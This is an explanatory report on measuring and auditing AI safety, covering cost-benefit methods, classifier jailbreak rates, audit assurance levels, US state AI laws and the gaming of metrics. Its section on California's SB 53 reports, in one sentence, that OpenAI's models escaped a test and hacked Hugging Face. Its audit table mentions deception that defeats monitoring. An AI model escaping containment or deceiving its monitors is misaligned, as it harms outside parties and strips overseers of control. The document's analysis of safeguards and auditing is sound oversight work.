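Comparing safeguards against different dangers requires probabilities and a common unit, such as expected deaths. Koessler and colleagues argue that a common unit would help companies divide safety resources consistently between, for example, cyberattacks and biological weapons. However, the method doesn't show how much risk reduction is enough. The staff trial reduces risk at low cost but leaves a 3% chance of harm, which may be far too high.

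#### A minimum safety budget

With a fixed budget of $2 million, Alder would buy the evaluation, which removes the most risk for that money. A minimum budget is attractive because it can be set without estimating probability or harm. It also protects safety work when profits fall or a product is late, and if every competitor has to spend the same share of revenue, none falls behind by doing so.

But a minimum budget only sets how much a company spends, so the company could meet it with ineffective work or by relabelling ordinary product testing as safety. A minimum budget is probably best as a backstop, with the company using cost per unit of risk reduced to decide how to spend it.

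#### Full social cost-benefit analysis

This method would rank the outside red team first because it has the highest net benefit to society. Of the four methods, only this one can weigh a product's possible harm against its benefits. It can therefore show that a risk limit is too strict, or that delaying a useful medical product would cause more deaths than it prevented.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers AI that could transform the economy. In the main scenario, AI raises economic growth to 30% a year but brings a one-off risk of human extinction. A planner acting for everyone would develop it only if that risk was below 0.28%. If nobody could stop its development, the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to remove the risk, even at the lowest estimates among AI experts. The first result depends heavily on a guess about the risk, since raising the estimate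 from 0.2% to 0.4% would reverse the planner's decision to go ahead.

Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to decisions with high uncertainty and harms that are hard to quantify. Benefits are hard to measure too. Koessler and colleagues describe how shipping regulators estimated the benefits of aviation from company revenues, then used that estimate to judge what risks were acceptable at sea. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI, because much of the value of a scientific discovery made with AI goes to people who never pay the company.

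Planners use *robust decision-making* to handle uncertainty about climate and disaster risks. They test each option against many possible futures instead of a single best estimate. Alder could do the same by comparing its options with the chance of a flaw at 1%, 5% and 10%. The red team is best for society at 5% and 10%, but at 1% it costs $2.0 million more than it saves. A cautious company could reasonably choose the evaluation, which is never the best option but is never more than $1.4 million worse than the best one. Every other option does worse than that in at least one case.

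### The financial argument that managers still need

Whichever method they use, managers still have to persuade people who could spend the money on something else. A finance director might agree that the evaluation would save society $3 million and still ask why Alder should pay for it. A risk limit doesn't remove this question unless the law or the board has made it binding.

Running costs and side effects can also determine whether a company uses a safeguard at all. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an early version of its filters against dangerous requests that withstood thousands of hours of attacks. That version "might not be practical to deploy" because it refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of computing power.

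But a financial argument doesn't have to claim a positive return. Alder's safety manager could write:

> The evaluation costs $2 million. We expect it to save us $0.6 million and to save other people $2.4 million. We would pay a net $1.4 million to prevent $2.4 million of harm to others.

The directors can then decide openly whether to pay. The manager should count other benefits to Alder, such as new contracts, but shouldn't raise the estimate of avoided losses just to make the return positive.

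### Two safeguards with measured effects

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are AI filters that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company trained them on examples generated from written rules about what is and isn't allowed. The figures below come from the 2025 announcement and from *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, which describes the 2026 successor.

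| | First version | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing cost | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Harmless requests wrongly refused | 0.38 percentage points more than without the filters | 0.05% |
| Protection | Attack success rate fell from 86% to 4.4% in an automated test | One high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts by human testers |

For a company that spends $100 million a year on computing to answer users (an invented figure), the extra cost would fall from $23.7 million to about $1 million. If its users sent 10 million harmless requests a day, wrong refusals would fall from about 38,000 to 5,000. The 38,000 figure is uncertain because it is based on only 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000 and the increase in refusals wasn't statistically significant.

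The two cost percentages aren't quite comparable, because the filters protected different models and the same filter adds a smaller percentage to the cost of a more expensive model. But *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also compares the filters' costs directly, and its figures imply that the earlier type costs roughly 27 times as much to run as its successor.

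The evidence for better protection is weaker. The two results in the table come from different kinds of test, so their attack rates aren't comparable. Cunningham and colleagues do give a common measure, the number of high-risk vulnerabilities that human testers found per attempt. Testers found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the earlier filters. At that rate, they would have found about 3.7 in 198,000 attempts on the successor, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. But even if the successor only matched the earlier filters' protection, it would do so at a small fraction of the cost.

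In October 2026, the Chinese AI company Moonshot announced that it had removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it planned to make publicly downloadable by 4 November. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the model scored 81.0% on the company's own hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the safety measures. The share of failed tasks therefore doubled, from 9.5% to 19%.

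The effect on real attacks could be much smaller, because attackers who find Kimi too weak can use DeepSeek's rival downloadable model instead. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the DeepSeek model scored 85.7% on the same test, while Moonshot's previous model scored only 33.3%. Moonshot said it aimed not to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with a downloadable model. Ziosi and colleagues warn about such comparisons, because if every company measures itself against its rivals' latest models, the total risk can keep rising while each release looks acceptable.

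The drops in attack success and in the hacking score measure how a model behaves in a test, not a financial return. To convert them into money, someone would have to estimate how many people would attempt an attack, how many would succeed only with the model's help, and how much damage they would do. At $1 million a year, Anthropic's successor filters would pay for themselves from society's point of view if they cut the yearly chance of a $10 billion attack by one in 10,000, but no test can show whether they do. Most of the savings would go to the people and organisations that escaped an attack, so the two companies' own returns would be lower than society's.

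## Checking, publishing and revising the figures

Alder bases its incident counts and calculated returns on records that outsiders can't see. Readers have more reason to trust a figure if an outsider given access to those records could recalculate it and get the same result.

Suppose Alder reports 12 serious incidents in 2 million sessions, or 6 per million (Alder's figures are invented here too). To make that number checkable, it needs:

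- a copy of the source data, such as complaints and session logs, as they stood on the day it calculated the figure
- a named owner who signs off the figure and answers questions about it, preferably someone whose bonus doesn't depend on it
- a written method detailed enough for a second analyst to arrive at 12 as well
- a review by someone outside the team whose work the number describes
- a public rule for corrections with a fixed threshold, such as any error that changes the rate by more than 5%

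The reviewer can trace the 12 incidents back to the records to confirm that they happened. But companies have little reason to invent incidents, so the more important check is to search the raw records for incidents that Alder left out. If the reviewer reads 300 of the 4,000 complaints that Alder didn't count and finds three that meet its definition, Alder probably missed about 40. The true number could be between about 8 and 116, but even 8 would raise the published rate by two-thirds.

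### Limited and reasonable assurance

*Assurance* is an independent party's check that a reported statement or number is accurate. Accountants usually offer it at two levels. For *limited assurance*, the reviewer mostly questions staff, compares the figure with earlier ones and follows up anything odd. The reviewer then gives a negative conclusion, such as "nothing came to our attention to suggest that the figure is wrong". For *reasonable assurance*, the reviewer tests enough of the underlying records to state positively that the figure is right in all important respects.

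A limited-assurance review could easily miss Alder's 40 uncounted incidents, because the reviewer might not read the complaints. A reasonable-assurance review should include a sample of them. By the rule of three, if a reviewer checks 60 random records and finds no mistakes, the share of all records with mistakes is probably below 5%.

Even reasonable assurance covers only whether Alder applied its own definition correctly, so an accountant can confirm a count of 12 incidents if the definition leaves out most of the harm.

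Companies rarely say which parts of an AI safety report an outsider has checked. Bogen and colleagues propose that HAIP reports should show whether anyone has independently audited parts of them, who did it, when, and what they found. Readers could then tell which parts had been checked and which only the company had vouched for. Alder could write: "In October, an accounting firm gave limited assurance on the incident rate and added two incidents to the count. Nobody outside the company has checked the training figures."

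### Proposals for auditing AI companies

An accountant can check a count of complaints, but checking a claim about a model's dangerous abilities takes different skills and much more access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for companies whose models are at most a year behind the most advanced, and gives loose estimates of the costs.

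| Level | Length | What auditors can see | What they could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | The model's answers, and a few internal documents | Gaps between written policy and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Months | Some of the model's internal workings, test logs, records of decisions, and staff in several departments | Problems in areas they didn't sample, and hidden training runs | $1 million or more |
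| 3. High | Several years | All models, training data and internal messages about safety | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Everything, with hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described level 1 as the peak of current practice and recommended it for all these companies. They wanted the most advanced companies to reach level 2 soon, and thought auditors could be ready for it by mid-2026. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible.

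Level 2 audits would make the biggest difference to published numbers. At level 1, auditors run their own tests but mostly accept the company's account of its practices without checking it. At level 2, they repeat a sample of the company's own tests, look for signs that it published only the favourable results, and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. They could therefore confirm or correct an attack success rate in a system card.

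The proposal also sets a condition under which audit findings expire. If Alder changes the model behind its assistant, an audit of the old version should lapse automatically, even if it is only a month old. Independence may be the hardest problem, because the company being audited usually pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and wait before moving to or from jobs in the industry, and at level 3 they would require someone other than the audited company to pay. Some of them work for organisations that test or insure AI and could gain from more auditing.

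Outside testers currently get much less than this. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that two outside groups had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. With so little time, testers may miss a dangerous ability. A report that cites an outside test should therefore give the number of days the testers had and whether they could turn off the model's filters or examine its internal workings.

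*Position* (2026), a more sceptical paper about the limits of behavioural tests, argues that regulators already demand safety claims that nobody can fully verify, and that people treat tests of a model's behaviour as more conclusive than they are. As a small goal for 2028, it suggests that a company's EU filing could include a certificate from a 72-hour audit of the model's internal workings, carried out on secure hardware. Until something like that exists, an auditor can give reasonable assurance that a test produced a 2% attack success rate, but not that the model is safe.

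### What the law requires in numbers

Laws on advanced AI mostly require descriptions and set deadlines. They specify very few measurements of safety.

| | EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, published in July 2025 | In force since January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 |
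| Figures about the model | Size, and the computing power and energy used in training, for regulators | None beyond the release date | None beyond the release date |
| Safety test results | A report to the EU's AI Office | A published summary | A published summary |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

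The EU figures in the second row describe inputs, so they help a regulator decide which models to examine but don't measure how safe a model is. The code also calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access, a term Charnock and colleagues criticise as undefined.

#### California

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties. When they release a model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. The law doesn't specify a test, a rate or a margin of error, so a company could probably comply by writing that the risk stayed below its own threshold.

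Developers report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law requires each report to include the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. It doesn't require developers to report how much people used the model, so the state can count incidents but can't calculate how many occur for a given amount of use.

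Companies and members of the public send these reports through a confidential portal, described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders can't count the first filings. Cal OES must produce anonymised totals each year from 1 January 2027.

Those totals may look reassuringly low because SB 53 defines an incident so narrowly. The total could be zero even if an AI system had broken into another company. Most of the law's incident categories require a death, an injury, or harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage. In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law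 didn't cover this hack. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had opposed the law but then asked the state to strengthen it.

California does not routinely check what companies publish. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, criticises the law because enforcement will depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, are more positive about SB 53 as a way to gather evidence, but also think California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI. In early September 2026, state lawmakers passed a framework for "Independent Verification Organizations" that can test models before release, according to Albergotti (2026), in *US needs nimble approach to technological governance*.

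SB 53 gives companies a reason to keep good records. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. If a published figure turns out to be wrong, the company could use its saved data and written method to show that the mistake was honest.

#### New York and other states

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and its amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments brought the act close to the California law. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm DWT, gives the same definition of a critical safety incident, so the hack of Hugging Face might not have counted in New York either.

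The main differences are the 72-hour deadline and a new state office with broad power to write rules, which it could use to require standard figures. Fines are $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The office's yearly report on incidents starts in January 2028, a year after California's.

Large developers must register under New York's RAISE Act by 1 January 2027, and registration had opened by mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The attorney general's new AI unit, named ASSET according to PYMNTS's *New York Creates AI Enforcement Unit as States Step Up Oversight* (2026), will lead enforcement. Illinois has also enacted a law based on transparency and incident reports (AEI's *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a growing consensus on publishing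 safety frameworks, which are mostly prose.

### What happened when the EU required standard metrics

The EU's Digital Services Act is a useful test of compulsory metrics. It requires online platforms to report regularly on how they moderate content, including "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated systems. The largest platforms must give these indicators for each official EU language. Companies designed their own reports at first, but in November 2024 the European Commission adopted common templates for data collected from July 2025. The first reports using them were due in early 2026.

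A shared template makes error rates comparable only if every platform counts errors in the same way. Suppose a platform's software removes 1 million posts. Users appeal against 20,000 of the removals and the platform reverses 5,000, so it could report an error rate of 0.5%. If its staff instead re-examined a random 1,000 removals and found 60 mistakes, the rate would be 6%. The first figure would also fall if the appeal form was as hard to find as Facebook's complaint form in Germany. Neither figure includes harmful posts that the software failed to remove. (These figures are invented.)

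Research on a related DSA dataset suggests that compulsory reporting also needs checking. Since September 2023, large platforms have had to submit a record of each moderation decision to a public database. Amaury Trujillo, Tiziano Fagni and Stefano Cresci analysed all 353 million records that eight large social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days, and compared them with the platforms' own reports. They found that the platforms only partly followed the database's structure and that a considerable share of the data was inconsistent. X had the most inconsistencies.

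That study came before the common templates, so it can't show whether they helped. The researchers could find the inconsistencies only because the individual records were public. Outsiders couldn't have detected them from a single percentage for each platform.

### Goodhart's law and signs of gaming

When people are rewarded for improving a number, the number often stops reflecting what it was chosen to measure. This is called *Goodhart's law*, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that statistical relationships tended to break down once governments relied on them to control the economy.

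For example, Alder's median time to fix a severe flaw is informative as long as staff mark a flaw as closed when they have fixed it. If their bonuses depend on the figure, they can improve it by working faster, but also by closing flaws before fixing them or reclassifying slow ones as minor.

| Sign | Example at Alder | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A target met exactly | Alder promises to fix severe flaws within 30 days. Staff close 22 on days 29 and 30, and one on days 31 and 32. | Count how many of the 22 staff later reopened |
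| A changed definition | Alder raises its threshold for a serious financial loss from $10,000 to $25,000, and the incident rate falls by a third. | Calculate both years under both definitions |
| Fewer reports without less harm | Complaints halve, but refunds and legal claims stay the same. | Compare the count with a source that the safety team doesn't control |
| Better test scores without better field results | The attack success rate falls from 8% to 2%, but customers lose as much money as before. | Run a new test that the developers haven't seen, and read a random sample of real sessions |

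Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation. A deadline may have prompted people to finish on time. Customer losses could stay level despite a better filter if attackers tried four times as often. The checks in the last column help to distinguish these cases from gaming.

Alder can also make gaming harder by publishing pairs of figures that are difficult to manipulate at the same time. An assistant that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, so Alder should report wrong refusals alongside that rate. Similarly, it should report the share of flaws that staff had to reopen alongside the time they took to fix them.

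Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors choose some of the metrics themselves instead of only checking those the company selected. A company can't easily prepare for a measure it doesn't know about. But a surprise measure has no history, so it works better as a check on the regular indicators than as a replacement for them.

### What to publish and what to keep confidential

Companies that decide what to announce mostly announce good news, as Strauss and colleagues found in US companies' filings about AI. Of the 7,440 filings with enough text to classify, a small language model rated 4,952 as positive in tone, 1,367 as negative and 1,121 as neutral. The filings were almost entirely about commercial matters, such as licensing deals, and rarely mentioned safety.

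This result is evidence about which events companies report, but not about whether they report them honestly, since a positive filing about a new contract can be accurate. The model also had only three categories available, so the result doesn't show how one-sided the positive filings were.

Strauss and colleagues propose a dedicated filing for AI incidents that significantly affect a business, modelled on a 2023 rule that gives companies four business days to report a major cyberattack. They also suggest that companies watch for statistically unusual changes in figures such as the rate of harmful outputs. Such a change would prompt the company's lawyers to consider a filing, but wouldn't automatically require one. When they wrote, OpenAI and Anthropic were private and not subject to these reporting rules. Anthropic has since filed to sell shares to the public.

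Some figures would help attackers if published. Suppose Alder's filter lets through 3% of attacks overall but 40% of those in one rarely used language. Customers need the overall rate, but publishing the 40% figure would reveal the weakness to attackers. Alder could give that figure to its auditor immediately and publish it once the filter works in that language.

Outside testers create a similar risk. Charnock and colleagues warn that testers with deep access may learn how to bypass a model's safeguards or work out design details that competitors would want. They think companies can manage most of this risk with methods other industries already use, such as temporary accounts and supervised reading rooms.

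Confidentiality can also make people more candid. Engineers may stop reporting near misses if each one appears in public under their team's name. But if only the company sees the reports, nobody outside can tell whether it acts on them. Publishing the company's total number of near misses and letting an auditor read the individual reports is a reasonable compromise.

| Figure | Who should see it |
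|---|---|
| Serious incidents, with the number of sessions | Everyone |
| Overall attack success rate | Everyone, without the prompts that worked |
| Near misses reported by staff | Everyone for the company total, and the auditor for each report |
| Attack success rate for a weakness not yet fixed | Regulator and auditor until the company fixes it |
| Computing power used for each research project | Regulator and auditor, with an industry total for everyone |

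Totals don't always protect confidentiality. If only Alder and Birch report to a regulator, and the regulator publishes a total of seven incidents, Alder can subtract its own two and learn that Birch had five. The most advanced models come from a handful of companies, so the state reports due in 2027 and 2028 could have this problem. The regulator could publish a range or combine several years, but readers would learn less.

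Regulators can also share figures with each other without publishing them. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already have.

A company that withholds a figure should at least tell readers that the figure exists. Under SB 53, a developer that redacts a published document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. Any company could adopt the same rule for a voluntary report. Saying "We measured this and gave the result to our auditor" is much more informative than saying nothing, which could also mean that the company never measured it.

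### Changing or retiring an indicator

Companies sometimes have good reasons to change a definition, but the change can create a false trend. Suppose Alder decides in 2027 to count financial losses above $5,000 as serious, instead of those above $10,000. These are its serious incidents per million sessions:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old definition | 8.0 | 6.0 | |
| New definition | 12.0 (estimate) | 9.0 | 7.5 |

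If Alder published each year's figure only under the definition in use that year, readers would see 8.0, 6.0 and 7.5 and conclude that incidents had risen by 25% in 2027, although they fell by 17% under the new definition.

Alder could avoid this by calculating the 2026 figure under both definitions. The new definition gave 1.5 times as many incidents that year, so Alder multiplied the 2025 figure by 1.5 to estimate the 2025 rate under the new definition. The ratio may have been different in 2025, which is why the table marks that figure as an estimate. If Alder still has the 2025 records, it should recount the incidents using the new definition instead.

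The same problem can affect official figures. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model. If the state raises or lowers the 10²⁶ threshold, its incident totals will cover a different set of companies, and part of any change in the totals will come from the new threshold.

These rules would let a company change its indicators without misleading anyone:

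1. Announce the change, and the reason for it, before the period it applies to. A company that waits until it has seen the results can pick the more flattering definition.
2. Have someone outside the team whose performance the number measures approve the change.
3. Report the old and new versions side by side for at least a year.
4. Recalculate earlier years from the source data. If that isn't possible, publish an estimate and label it, or mark a break in the series and don't draw a line across it.
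5. Give a substantially different measure a new name, so that nobody mistakes it for the old one.
6. Retire an indicator only for a stated reason, such as that every product now gets full marks or that no reader uses it any more. If the latest figures were getting worse, keep reporting it for another year.
7. Leave the old figures and their definitions online, with a note of the last period they cover and what replaced them.
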